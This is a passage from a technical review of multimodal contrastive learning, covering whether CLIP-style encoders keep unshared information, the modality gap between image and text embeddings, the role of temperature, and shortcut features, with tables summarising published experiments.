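Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) prove the result that is hardest to reconcile with a free colour block, in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables*. They analyse InfoNCE with a learned temperature, without restricting the form of the encoders or requiring the embedding size to match the data. Their similarity is an inner product divided by the average lengths of the two kinds of embedding, which they find comparable to cosine similarity in experiments. Theorem 2 states that the encoders that minimise the loss have exactly the intrinsic dimension of the shared variables, even if the embedding has room for more. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary, after allowing for curvature. A colour block would add to the image encoder's dimension,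 so the theorem appears to exclude it.

The theorem assumes that some image encoder and text encoder can give the two members of every pair identical embeddings, up to overall scale, while also capturing as much mutual information as possible. If a picture of a square sometimes comes with the word "circle", no informative encoders can do this. The toy data with 3 per cent caption errors therefore fall outside the theorem, and on those data the encoders with and without colour tie exactly. Uesaka and colleagues doubt that perfect alignment is realistic for images and text in general, because one caption fits many images and one image fits many captions.

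When the pairs are free of errors, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so no positive temperature is best. At any given temperature, an encoder without a colour block has larger differences between its similarities and a slightly lower loss. An encoder with a colour block can reach the same loss at a lower temperature, and both can approach the same best loss. Which of them counts as a minimiser depends on the definition of the minimum. Gui and colleagues define it through a series of approximations with a lower limit on the temperature at each stage, and the theorem's statement does not make clear whether this limit excludes the colour block.

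The paper explains its dimension result by arguing that any dimension beyond the shared ones would vary when the shared variables are held fixed, so the two embeddings could not be equal. This argument again depends on equality, but the theorem concludes only that all true pairs have the same similarity and that no mismatched pair has a higher one. The encoder with a colour block also meets these conditions. The formal definition of intrinsic dimension is another problem, because it allows any measurable one-to-one recoding of the embedding. Such a recoding can pack two numbers into one, for instance by interleaving their digits, so the definition as written does not distinguish one dimension from two. The result presumably requires the recoding to be continuous.

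The conflict remains unresolved for error-free pairs, but the theorem does identify a real pressure against encoding unshared details. As long as a lower temperature would still reduce the loss, any length the encoder uses for those details could instead help separate true pairs from false ones. In a synthetic experiment by Gui and colleagues with two shared variables and three output dimensions, the trained encoders ended up using only two dimensions. The same pressure would act on CLIP whenever its temperature is at the cap or falls too slowly to offset the colour block.

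The table lists the loss each result concerns and the assumption that result depends on. Results with no named source come from the derivation with the colour block.

| Source | Loss or objective | Deciding assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesaka and colleagues | Two-directional InfoNCE in the limit of large batches | Scores can take any value | The best scores are the pointwise mutual information plus a constant |
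| Derivation with the colour block | InfoNCE with cosine similarity and a learned temperature | Spare dimensions, and a temperature free to fall | An encoder can keep colour in full at the same loss |
| Almudévar and colleagues | InfoNCE, with and without a squared-distance term | A lower InfoNCE loss means more shared information | InfoNCE favours sufficient embeddings; the added term favours minimal ones |
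| Dufumier and colleagues | None appears in the proof | The task needs almost no unshared information | Nearly all the information about the task is redundant |
| Liang and colleagues | Standard contrastive learning | Each embedding adds nothing about the target once the other modality is known | Unshared information about the task is lost |
| Choi and Kwak | Maximal mutual information across modalities | Embeddings depend only on the shared factor | Unshared information about the task is lost |
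| Shihata | Mutual information minus a compression penalty | A positive penalty, or exactly equal embeddings | The objective disfavours unique information, and equal embeddings exclude it |
| Daunhawer and colleagues | Distance between paired embeddings minus entropy | Exactly equal embeddings, with one output per content factor | Embeddings contain all of the content and nothing else |
| Thoreau and colleagues | Prediction error plus alignment by linear regression | Both jobs compete for the same $K$ dimensions | Alignment and prediction conflict |
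| Gui and colleagues | InfoNCE with a learned temperature | Paired embeddings can be equal and still capture maximal information | Embeddings have the dimension of the shared variables |

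## Controlled experiments with known shared and unshared features

Experiments can test whether an encoder drops details that do not help reduce its loss. Captioned photographs are a poor starting point because nobody knows exactly what a caption shares with its picture, so several researchers have built datasets in which they choose the shared factors themselves. Their results conflict. In one experiment, a probe could barely detect an unshared texture, while in another, the encoder kept more than half of the information about an unshared colour.

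### Pairs of images that share only a shape

Dufumier and colleagues used Trifeature, a dataset of simple pictures that each show one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained on 800 of the 1,000 combinations, with three randomly rotated versions of each, and kept 200 for testing. Both "modalities" were images. The two images in a pair had the same shape, but their textures and colours varied independently, so they shared $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. Each modality had its own encoder, an AlexNet (an early convolutional network) with a 512-number embedding. They trained the encoders on 10,000 pairs with CLIP's loss, then used linear probes to predict shape and texture. Chance accuracy was 10 per cent for each.

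Dufumier and colleagues report that the encoders captured shape perfectly and lost texture completely. *InfMasking* (2025), which follows the same design, gives accuracies of 100.0 per cent for shape and 11.6 per cent for texture. *HRIL* (2026) lists identical figures, which suggests that they come from a single set of runs rather than a replication. *InfMasking: A Unified Variational Framework* (2026) also reports near-chance texture accuracy for this baseline. If the probe's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong textures, 11.6 per cent accuracy corresponds to about 0.002 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the texture.

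When the encoders also had to match altered versions of the same image, texture accuracy rose to 86.9 per cent and shape accuracy stayed at 99.7 per cent. The embedding therefore has room for both, and the network lost texture only when nothing in the training objective rewarded keeping it.

The same paper also shows that an encoder may not retain a feature even when the loss rewards it. Dufumier and colleagues propose a method called CoMM, which combines the features of both images and matches two randomly altered versions of the whole pair. Both versions show the same texture, so the loss rewards encoding it, and a probe recovered the first image's texture 84.4 per cent of the time. When they stopped randomly cropping the first image, this fell to 25.7 per cent, although both versions still showed the texture. Presumably the encoder could now match the versions by something easier, such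 as the object's position.

Dufumier and colleagues also tested synergy by assigning a colour to each texture and training only on pairs in which the second image had the colour assigned to the first image's texture. They then used a linear probe to classify whether test pairs followed this rule. The encoders trained with CLIP's loss scored 50.0 per cent, the same as guessing. This is much weaker evidence of lost information than the texture result. In these training pairs one image's texture determines the other's colour, so the loss rewards learning both properties. But a linear probe on two concatenated embeddings can only add a score for the texture to a score for the colour, and no such sum separates matching pairs from the rest, even if the embeddings contain both properties perfectly. Dufumier and colleagues give the same reason for CoMM's score of 50.0 per cent when they replaced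 its fusion module with a linear one. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings would be a better test, because a model that had learned the rule would give matching pairs a higher similarity.

### Leaving one factor out of the description

Almudévar and colleagues paired each image with a list of the factors that generated it and left one factor off the list. If contrastive training removed unshared information, the image embedding would contain nothing about the missing factor. They measured this with an uncertainty reduction ratio,

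$$\text{URR}=\frac{\hat I(Z;N)}{H(N)}$$

where $N$ is the missing factor, $Z$ is the image embedding and $H(N)$ is the uncertainty about the factor before anyone looks at the embedding. The estimate $\hat I$ comes from a linear classifier, so it is a lower bound. A ratio of zero means that the classifier found nothing. With four equally likely colours, a classifier that could always narrow the choice to two would have a ratio of 50 per cent.

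The image encoder was a ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, and a small fully connected network encoded the list. The temperature was learned, starting at 0.07, and batches held 128 pairs. The three datasets were DSprites (flat white shapes on black), MPI3D (a robot arm holding an object) and Shapes3D (a coloured object in a simple room). Almudévar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small vision transformer. The table gives the ratio, as a percentage, for each kind of missing factor, first for the ResNet and then for the transformer.

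| Missing factor | DSprites | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location (viewing angle in Shapes3D) | 16.1 / 2.8 | 12.4 / 2.8 | 8.5 / 1.1 |
| Shape | 77.1 / 64.9 | 10.3 / 7.0 | 8.7 / 8.7 |
| Size | 66.3 / 30.7 | 37.8 / 20.8 | 7.2 / 6.9 |
| Object colour | not applicable | 68.8 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 53.5 |

The ResNet's embeddings kept some information about every factor, but the amount varied widely. The transformer kept far less than the ResNet about location and nearly as much about colour. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network's built-in biases may explain why some factors survive better than others. Those biases can't fully explain the results for shape, since both architectures kept most of the shape information on DSprites and little of it on the other two datasets.

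The symmetry of the shapes in DSprites may account for part of the difference. The dataset contains squares, ellipses and hearts. A square looks nearly the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, but a heart does so only after a full turn. Because the factor list gives the exact orientation, the best prediction is spread over about four orientations for a square and concentrated on one for a heart. The loss is lowest when the scores reflect these probabilities, so distinguishing squares from hearts helps the encoder reduce it, even though the list omits shape. Some of the 77 per cent would then be information that helps lower the loss. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't extend to object colour in Shapes3D, where a change of hue leaves the other factors just as visible.

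Image encoders tended to keep less information about the missing factor when they were deeper or trained at a higher fixed temperature, although some factors were more sensitive to temperature than others. The temperature effect fits the earlier derivation, in which an encoder that uses part of its embedding for colour needs a lower temperature to keep the same scores. In the error-free toy data with perpendicular shape vectors, using half of the embedding's squared length for colour raises the loss by 0.16 at a temperature of 1 but by only about 0.0001 at 0.07.

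Almudévar and colleagues then added their penalty on the distance between paired embeddings, with weight $\beta$. At a fixed temperature of 0.01, a larger $\beta$ removed more information about the missing factors, along with some of the shared information. When the model could learn its temperature, the temperature fell as $\beta$ rose, and the embeddings kept much more information about the missing factors. At the largest values of $\beta$, they held about as much unshared information as they did without the penalty.

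They call this "information homeostasis" and leave the cause open. Their own formula for the gradient suggests part of an answer. The pull that brings a true pair together has strength

$$\frac{1-p}{\tau}+2\beta$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the true partner. If $p$ is one half, the contrastive part is about 7 at a temperature of 0.07 and 50 at 0.01. A falling temperature therefore makes the penalty weaker in comparison. CLIP also learns its temperature, so adding a penalty to it may remove less than an experiment at a fixed temperature would suggest.

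### Simulated factors and rendered scenes

Daunhawer and colleagues used more flexible probes and found nearly complete removal of image-specific information. Their simulations started with random numbers, five each for content, style (the partly shared factors) and modality-specific factors. A different random, invertible network scrambled the numbers for each modality. The encoders had five outputs, one per content factor, and were trained with InfoNCE at a fixed temperature of 1, using Euclidean distance for similarity. The researchers then used nonlinear regression to predict the original numbers from the embeddings. The score, $R^2$, is the fraction of variance the regression explains on new data, so it is about zero when the embedding doesn't help predict the numbers.

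In all five versions of the simulation, content scored between 0.95 and 1.00 and the modality-specific factors scored 0.00. Style also scored 0.00 when it was independent of content and its components were independent of each other. This is more surprising, because the modalities partly share style, so encoding it could lower the InfoNCE loss. However, there were only five outputs, and the content factors took up all of them.

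When style depended on content, the style score rose as high as 0.89. To test whether the encoder had represented style or the regression had only inferred it from content, Daunhawer and colleagues shuffled the content among the test examples. When the causal link from content to style was the only dependence, the style score dropped from 0.87 to 0.03, so the encoder had represented almost no style. When the factors within each group were also statistically dependent, some style remained after shuffling. Such dependence reduces the effective number of content factors, which leaves room for the encoder to represent other information.

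They use their image–text dataset, Multimodal3DIdent, to test what happens when the embedding has spare capacity. Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a cow or a teapot, under a coloured spotlight. The caption gives the object's shape and position, and names its colour using a randomly chosen palette, so colour is only partly shared. The object's rotation, the spotlight's position and the background colour appear only in the image, while the choice among five phrasings appears only in the text. They train a ResNet-18 and a small convolutional text encoder on 125,000 pairs, using cosine similarity and a temperature of 1.

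Shape and position were easy to recover once the embedding had three or four dimensions. With more dimensions, the embedding also encoded the object's colour. In a version where all factors were independent, colour appeared only above four dimensions. The image-specific factors were mostly absent at every embedding size. The extra dimensions thus encoded partly shared information, which lowers the loss, rather than unshared information, which doesn't. Daunhawer and colleagues got the same result for image-specific factors using pairs of rendered teapots, one rubber and one metal, whose factors all varied continuously.

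The text encoder, however, kept some information about phrasing, which the image does not contain. A probe identified the phrasing with 48 to 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being a discrete choice, which their theorem does not allow. Their further simulations only partly support that explanation. Accuracy on discrete modality-specific factors stayed at chance when the content was continuous, but the encoders kept a good deal of style when the content was discrete and had few classes. Discrete content may not fill the embedding, which would leave room for style, and the shared factors in the image–text dataset were all discrete.

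The fixed temperature makes this experiment a severe test. With cosine similarity and a temperature of 1, the true caption's score can exceed a false one's by at most 2. Even with that gap over every false caption, the true caption would receive a probability of only 2.8 per cent in a batch of 256. The loss therefore stays high however well the encoder separates the pairs, and using any of the embedding's length to encode rotation or background separates them less. At CLIP's much lower temperatures, the pressure to discard these features is far weaker.

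### Alignment without false pairs

Shihata tested a loss that, unlike CLIP's, has no false pairs to push apart. It pulls the two normalised embeddings of a pair together, and a second term, SIGReg, keeps the embeddings from collapsing to a point by pushing their distribution towards a Gaussian that is equally wide in every direction. The data are two streams of numbers, called "vision" and "text", which mix a shared factor, a private factor for each stream and a factor that requires both streams. Shihata trained on 3,000 pairs for 300 steps and repeated the experiment with two random seeds.

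A probe identified the private visual factor 79.5 per cent of the time from the original features and 55.3 per cent of the time after alignment. Accuracy on the private text factor fell from 77.3 to 51.9 per cent, with a large spread between seeds, while accuracy on the shared factor fell only from 84.6 to 81.1 per cent. Shihata takes these results as confirmation that alignment keeps only redundant information.

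Linear regression on the same embeddings predicted the private visual factor with an $R^2$ of 0.96 before alignment and 0.79 after it, so most of the factor was still there. But the unexplained variance had grown fivefold, from 4 to 21 per cent, which is a serious loss for a task that needs precise values. Classification accuracy, which fell to 55.3 per cent, is also probably still above chance. The original features contain an estimated 1.49 bits about the label for the shared factor, so that label must have more than two classes. If the private labels have as many classes, guessing would get at most a third of them right.

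Exact alignment would have removed all the private information, but Shihata's embeddings were only approximately aligned. SIGReg may also have helped preserve the private factors, because it pushes the embedding to vary in every direction. If the shared factor doesn't supply enough variation, private information can supply the rest.

Thoreau and colleagues used their own version of Trifeature, in which both modalities contain the shape, but only the first contains texture and only the second contains colour. They trained encoders on labels for all three features while also training them to make one embedding predictable from the other. They then varied the weight on alignment and plotted the label-prediction loss against the alignment loss. Better-aligned encoders predicted their labels less well, though the difference was not significant at small weights. The curve uses only training losses.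 It is evidence that the two goals can compete in a nonlinear network, but it doesn't show how much texture information CLIP's loss would remove.

### Why did texture vanish and colour survive?

The table compares the main measurements. A value matching the last column would mean that the probe detected nothing.

| Experiment | Loss and temperature | Unshared factor | Probe result | Level with no information |
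|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dufumier and colleagues, accuracy from *InfMasking* | CLIP's loss | Texture | 11.6% accuracy, linear | 10% |
| Almudévar and colleagues, ResNet | InfoNCE, learned from 0.07 | Object colour | URR of 54.1% and 68.8%, linear | 0% |
| Almudévar and colleagues, ResNet | InfoNCE, learned from 0.07 | Location | URR of 8.5% to 16.1%, linear | 0% |
| Daunhawer and colleagues, simulation | InfoNCE, fixed at 1 | Five private numbers | $R^2$ of 0.00, nonlinear | 0 |
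| Daunhawer and colleagues, images and text | InfoNCE, fixed at 1 | Rotation, spotlight position, background colour | Mostly absent, nonlinear | $R^2$ of 0 |
| Shihata | Distance between pairs plus SIGReg | Private visual factor | 55.3% accuracy; $R^2$ of 0.79, linear | Not stated for accuracy; 0 for $R^2$ |

The loss does not explain which features survived. Texture was lost but object colour was kept under essentially the same objective, and Shihata's loss left much of the private information in place even though it directly penalises differences between paired embeddings.

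The choice of metric matters for some comparisons but can't explain the main conflict. Shapes3D has ten object hues, or 3.3 bits. A ratio of 54.1 per cent leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty, and a well-calibrated classifier with that much uncertainty would be right between 35 and 77 per cent of the time, still far above 11.6 per cent. The metric matters more for location. DSprites has 32 horizontal positions, and a ratio of 16.1 per cent is compatible with an accuracy as low as 5.5 per cent, against 3.1 per cent for guessing, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy might well have concluded that training had removed the location.

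Daunhawer and colleagues have the strongest evidence that modality-specific information is removed, because their nonlinear probes also failed to recover it. The Trifeature experiment reported a linear test for texture, and a nonlinear probe might have recovered more. It would have to recover much more to match the results for object colour, which also came from linear probes.

Temperature may well explain why Daunhawer and colleagues' results differ from those of Almudévar and colleagues. Daunhawer and colleagues fixed it at 1, and Almudévar and colleagues found that higher temperatures remove more modality-specific information. Temperature explains the Trifeature result less easily, because Dufumier and colleagues describe their baseline as using CLIP's loss, which normally has a learned temperature.

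A larger embedding did not preserve unshared information either. The encoder that lost texture had 512 outputs. The joint embedding on DSprites kept most of the information about shape, though it presumably had only 16 dimensions, the size of the factor encoder's last layer. Architecture made a clear difference to location and much less to colour. Depth is an unlikely cause of the conflicting results, because AlexNet lost texture with only eight layers of learned weights, while the 20-layer ResNet kept colour.

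The type of pairing also differs. Trifeature pairs two images, each with its own texture, whereas a factor list contains only information it shares with the image. When two images are paired, any texture encoded in one embedding can produce accidental similarities with textures in the other, so training has to suppress the textures or move them into separate directions. But Daunhawer and colleagues found image-specific factors mostly absent whether images were paired with captions or with other images, so the type of pairing alone does not explain the different results.

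A more promising explanation is that information about an unshared factor survives when the encoder needs similar information for the shared ones. In Trifeature, the encoder only had to sort images into ten shapes, and neither texture nor colour helps with that. In Shapes3D, the list still gave the colours of the floor and the wall when the object's colour was missing, so the encoder had to be sensitive to colour anyway and could easily have retained the object's hue too. MPI3D is similar, since its colour category covers both the object and a ring in the scene, and only one of them was missing at a time. Location is an obvious weak point for this explanation, because little information about horizontal position survived even though a network that reports vertical position must be sensitive to position.

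Real captions are probably closer to the Shapes3D case. They often mention the colour of one object but not another, so a CLIP encoder needs colour features even when a particular caption doesn't mention colour. If so, the encoder would be more likely to discard a property that captions never mention than one they mention sometimes.

A direct test would leave all the colours in Shapes3D off the list at once and check whether the object's hue survives. Almudévar and colleagues came close to this when they trained 100 models per dataset with random sets of factors missing. They used the models to show that embeddings with more unshared information were less well aligned, but did not report which factors survived in which combinations.

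None of the five studies runs the Trifeature pairs at several temperatures, or replaces one image of each pair with a factor list while keeping everything else the same. Dufumier and colleagues also did not report a probe for colour, which was as unshared as texture in their pairs and would allow the closest comparison with Shapes3D. Another missing control is an untrained encoder. Random convolutional features can already carry a good deal of colour, so a ratio of 54 per cent could mean that training preserved the information or that it removed much of what was there at the start. Only Shihata compares the private factors before and after training, and that experiment does not use InfoNCE.

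## Experiments that vary what the captions say

In the experiments that withheld a factor, captions either always named it or never did. Web captions, by contrast, nearly always name the main object, sometimes give its colour and rarely mention the lighting. Several research groups have therefore kept the images fixed and changed the text. Sparser captions make the trained models worse, but part of the damage is poor alignment between images and texts, which can occur even when the image embeddings still contain the detail.

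### Guessing what the caption will mention

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, use the term information imbalance for pairs in which the image contains more information than its caption. The image encoder never sees the caption, so it has to produce one embedding that suits any caption the image might have. They argue that it does best by giving most of the embedding to details that captions usually mention, and a smaller scale or fewer dimensions to those they mention occasionally. The text encoder can encode everything in the caption, because whatever a caption mentions is almost certainly in the image.

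To test this, they built a dataset called MAD (Multi-modal Attributes and Digits). Each image shows a handwritten digit with five attributes: stroke thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. A full caption lists the digit and all five attributes in random order, for example "yellow-swelling-thickening-9-large-fracture". They shortened the captions in steps, down to the digit and one attribute, without changing the images, and trained small CLIP models on each version. Models trained on captions with more attributes were more accurate and less biased towards the digit.

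They measure this bias, which they call object bias, by how much a shared object raises the similarity of two images compared with a shared attribute:

$$\text{MOAD}=\tfrac12\big(s^+_{\text{object}}-s^-_{\text{object}}\big)-\tfrac12\big(s^+_{\text{attribute}}-s^-_{\text{attribute}}\big)$$

Here $s^+$ is the average similarity of images that have the same object or attribute, and $s^-$ is the average for images that differ in it. A positive score means objects have more influence.

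Attribute words are more frequent than object words in LAION-2B, a large web dataset, so word frequency does not explain the bias towards objects. Schrodi and colleagues propose that the bias depends on how often captions name a factor when it is present in the image. In one version of MAD, every word was equally common across the dataset. Since there are ten digits but only two sizes, every caption named the digit, while 70 per cent named the colour and 20 per cent the size. The image embeddings had a bias of 0.34 to 0.41, depending on their number of dimensions. When every caption named every factor, the bias fell to between 0.14 and 0.22. Making colour or thickness the factor that every caption named produced a bias towards that factor instead. The bias that remains with complete captions must have another source, perhaps that digits are easier to tell apart than fractures.

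Object bias is a poor measure of missing information. In the toy data with perpendicular shape and colour vectors, an image encoder scores $\tfrac12-b^2$ if colour makes up a share $b^2$ of its embedding's squared length. At $b^2=0.01$ the score is 0.49, against 0.50 for an encoder with no colour at all, although the embedding with $b^2=0.01$ holds both bits of colour. Accuracy on MAD has a similar weakness, because it comes from comparing images with words.

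Schrodi and colleagues found that most of 98 released models were biased towards objects, and that the bias was smaller in models trained on more data. Less biased models were not clearly better at recognising attributes. Models that were good at recognising objects tended to be good at recognising attributes too.

The same researchers then trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million web images with captions. They used whole captions for the first model, a random half of each caption for the second, and a random quarter for the third, always as an unbroken run of words. The whole-caption and half-caption models ended with nearly the same validation loss, but the whole-caption model was clearly better at retrieving the right match. Halving the captions also widened the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings, and quartering them widened it further.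 The researchers did not report object bias for these models.

### Why image and text embeddings separate

The simplest measure of the modality gap is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Schrodi and colleagues add a relative measure, which compares the distance between matching pairs with the typical distances within each modality. On MAD, both measures shrank as captions named more attributes, and training with complete captions could close even a large initial gap. This is evidence against an older explanation that two randomly initialised encoders start in different regions and training merely preserves the separation.

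Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) argue in *It's Not a Modality Gap* that the contrastive loss itself causes the gap. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and trained on 2,048 pairs of identical images, after shifting the embeddings so that there was no gap at the start. Training drove the loss to zero. The average embeddings from the two encoders ended only 0.06 apart, but a linear classifier could perfectly identify which encoder had produced each embedding. Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same distance, 0.058. When they randomly cropped the second image half of the time, the distance rose to 0.265. The loss can therefore create a small gap by itself, and the gap becomes much larger when the paired content doesn't match exactly.

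Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, found that temperature strongly affects the gap between modalities. They trained two encoders with identical starting weights on differently altered versions of the same handwritten digits. The encoders' average embeddings ended 0.75 apart at a fixed temperature of 0.01, but only 0.07 apart at 0.09. At a low temperature, ranking a false partner above the true one adds a large amount to the loss. If the model can't avoid some of these errors, it can reduce the loss from them by squeezing all the similarities closer together. Placing one modality's embeddings in a tight cluster far from the other modality has this effect.

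A short derivation, separate from the published ones, connects these results. Take two encoders whose embeddings $f_0$ and $t_0$ have the same average, and add a dimension that holds $c$ for every image and $-c$ for every caption:

$$f=\big(\sqrt{1-c^2}\,f_0,\;c\big),\qquad t=\big(\sqrt{1-c^2}\,t_0,\;-c\big),\qquad f\cdot t=(1-c^2)\,f_0\cdot t_0-c^2$$

The last term is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the loss. As with the colour block, lowering the temperature can exactly offset the factor $1-c^2$, so the averages can be $2c$ apart without changing the loss. If the temperature is fixed, adding the gap has the same effect as raising the temperature to $\tau/(1-c^2)$, which would help a model whose temperature is too low for how uncertain its pairs are.

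Schrodi and colleagues observed something close to this when they took the model trained on whole captions and continued training it on quarter captions, which make the true partner harder to predict. The gap grew considerably more with a frozen temperature than with a learned one, while the model's predictions reached a similar level of uncertainty in both cases. They don't claim that the gap causes the change in uncertainty. The derivation suggests it is at most a small part of the cause, since a distance of 0.75 is equivalent to raising the temperature by only 16 per cent. Most of the squeezing must come from embeddings bunching together within each modality.

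In Mager and colleagues' experiment with two digit encoders, neither view contained more information than the other, so there was no information imbalance. But as with sparse captions, each side contained details that the other did not predict. Uncertainty about the paired input, combined with a low temperature, explains more of the results than imbalance alone does.

### Does the gap measure lost information?

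In the derivation, the gap can vary in size while the embeddings hold exactly the same information. Tests on trained models also provide little evidence that the gap measures what training discarded.

One test is to remove the gap between image and text embeddings and see whether performance changes. Schrodi and colleagues shifted text embeddings towards the images in a CLIP model, using one averaged embedding for each object or attribute word. The average cosine similarity between corresponding word and image directions rose from 0.39 to 0.86, but accuracy on attributes stayed at 19.7 per cent. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *The Geometry of Compromise* when they subtracted each modality's average from its embeddings. The distance between the averages fell from 0.686 to 0.020, but the quality of captions generated from the image embeddings did not change.

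Liu and colleagues therefore separate this offset from the distribution gap, which is the average cosine distance between paired embeddings after subtracting both averages. The distribution gap predicted performance on tasks such as captioning far better than the raw distance did ($R^2$ of 0.986 against 0.691). But a large distribution gap can also mean that an embedding has kept more information, since a colour block increases both the gap and the squared distance between paired embeddings.

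Comparisons across released models are hard to interpret. Among the 98 models, those with a larger gap performed slightly better, but model size, embedding size and dataset size were all more strongly related to performance than the gap was. Schrodi and colleagues then compared only models trained on the same data, using five groups of 7 to 20 models and two benchmarks. With their relative measure, a smaller gap went with better performance in seven of the ten comparisons. Only three of the ten were statistically significant, and in one of those a larger gap went with better performance. These results only weakly support their view that closing the gap helps.

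Mager and colleagues provide a better test, because they closed the gap in several ways while fine-tuning the same CLIP model on COCO, a dataset of photographs with five captions each. One method raised the temperature to 0.70. Another, from Fahim and colleagues, added terms that pull pairs together and spread the embeddings out. Their own method took some of the false partners from the same modality, so that an image also had to differ from other images, and moving the modalities apart no longer lowered the loss. They also trained linear probes to recognise 80 kinds of object from the image embeddings.

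| Fine-tuning method | Distance between averages | Object probe on images (mean average precision, %) | Correct caption ranked first (%) | Zero-shot ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, learned temperature | 0.88 | 18.2 | 75.8 | 51.9 |
| InfoNCE, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 70.5 | 49.7 | 15.5 |
| InfoNCE with added terms | 0.12 | 60.0 | 76.3 | 43.6 |
| 1% of false partners from the same modality | 0.12 | 17.9 | 75.8 | 54.0 |
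| 50% of false partners from the same modality | 0.05 | 28.9 | 75.2 | 46.3 |

Two of these models have the same gap of 0.12, yet the object probe scores 60.0 on one and 17.9 on the other. The probe also does about equally well at gaps of 0.88 and 0.12, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what a probe can find. The score of 17.9 doesn't necessarily mean that the embeddings lack information about the objects. The probes were trained while the encoders were still changing, and at low temperatures the embeddings occupy a narrow region. Differences between objects are small there, so a probe may need longer to learn them.

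### Larger text encoders

The text encoder can also worsen the match between images and captions without degrading the image features. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* tests every combination of five image encoders and six text encoders, trained on CC12M and on a smaller dataset. With most image encoders, average zero-shot performance rose and then fell as the text encoder grew. Linear-probe performance on the image features never declined. On COCO pairs, larger text encoders spread the embeddings more evenly but left images further from their own captions.

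Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, repaired the damage when the researchers applied it only to the text encoder. For one mid-sized image encoder paired with the largest text encoder, it raised the average zero-shot score from 37.0 to 39.3 per cent, above the 38.2 per cent that the same image encoder reached with its best-sized text encoder. It also brought images and captions closer together. Applying it only to the image encoder lowered the score by up to 0.7 points.

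The researchers suspected that an oversized text encoder keeps noise peculiar to the captions. This is plausible, since Daunhawer and colleagues' text encoder kept some information about phrasing that no image contained. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because several of the models with oversized text encoders were better at retrieval on pairs held out from CC12M than the models with the best zero-shot scores. Phrasing unrelated to the picture could not help find the right picture, so some of what the larger encoders learned must be shared between CC12M's images and captions, even though it didn't carry over to other datasets. For example, if certain websites pair a style of photograph with a style of writing, that pattern would help match images with captions in CC12M but be useless elsewhere.

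### When shared content goes unlearned

Captions can also misdirect training by adding something too easy to match to the image. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) gave each photograph a unique number, printed its digits across the top of the image, and added the same digits to the end of each caption. Each image and caption still shared everything they had before, plus the number. The researchers used these data to fine-tune CLIP and to train a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch.

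With the numbers present, both models matched test images and captions perfectly. The researchers then removed the numbers and scored each model by adding up six retrieval percentages, for a maximum of 600. Training on numbered data lowered CLIP's total on COCO from 447.5 to 149.4, below its total before any fine-tuning. On Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photos, CLIP's total fell from 543.5 to 436.2. VSE++'s total on Flickr30k fell from 409.0 to 3.4, so it had learned almost nothing except the numbers.

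This failure differs from losing unshared detail because the models neglected the photographs' descriptions, which the images and captions still shared. As a control, Bleeker and colleagues put the numbers on only the images or only the captions. CLIP's performance did not drop, and VSE++ lost only a little when the numbers were in the captions, so the harm came mainly from having the numbers in both.

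The experiment fits the earlier point that the loss requires only enough shared information to tell the pairs in a batch apart, since a unique number is enough for any batch. When the researchers drew the numbers from a smaller range, so that more pairs in a batch had the same one, the models learned more of the other content. Few web captions contain anything that distinguishes pairs as easily as a unique number, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary CLIP training.

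Two existing remedies helped in part. The first also trains the caption embedding to reproduce the output of a separate sentence encoder, which raised VSE++'s Flickr30k total from 3.4 to 274.6. The second perturbs whichever features the model currently relies on. It raised fine-tuned CLIP's total from 436.7 to 495.2 but left VSE++'s near zero.

### Several captions for one image

Captions of the same image often describe different parts of it. In *SmartCLIP* (2025), Xie, Lingjing and colleagues give the example of a teddy bear that one caption describes as holding a pen and another as sitting in a chair. They argue that matching the image to the first caption pushes the encoder to discard the chair, and matching it to the second pushes it to discard the pen. Bleeker and colleagues similarly state a theorem that an encoder trained contrastively with several captions per image can't keep everything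 the captions mention. But they assume that the image embedding keeps only the information the image shares with whichever caption is in use.

The contrastive loss can reward an image encoder for keeping information that only some captions mention. Suppose that half of the toy captions name only the shape and half name only the colour. No information is common to all of an image's captions, but the image shares two bits with a randomly chosen caption. An encoder that kept only the shape would have to guess whenever the caption named a colour, so its best possible loss would be one bit higher than that of an encoder that kept both.

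Conflict between captions instead keeps the image embedding from matching any single caption closely, though the encoder loses no information. If the embedding gives half of its squared length to shape and half to colour, its similarity with a caption that names only one of them is at most 0.71. If ten properties shared the squared length equally, the limit would be 0.32.

*SmartCLIP* addresses this by adding a small network that reads the caption and selects which dimensions of the image embedding to compare with it. The loss then compares the caption with only those dimensions, and a penalty keeps the selection small. The pen and the chair can then occupy different dimensions, and when a caption omits the chair, the loss does not act on the chair's dimensions.

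Xie and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in this way on about a million images with long, detailed captions from the ShareGPT4V dataset. They compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and with Long-CLIP, an earlier method for long captions. The table gives results for the ViT-L/14 models. The retrieval columns give the percentage of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first.

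| Model | COCO, short captions | ShareGPT4V, long captions | Zero-shot ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.1 | 81.8 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on long captions | 37.9 | 95.3 | not reported |
| Long-CLIP | 62.8 | 95.8 | 72.9 |
| *SmartCLIP* | 66.0 | 97.9 | 72.5 |

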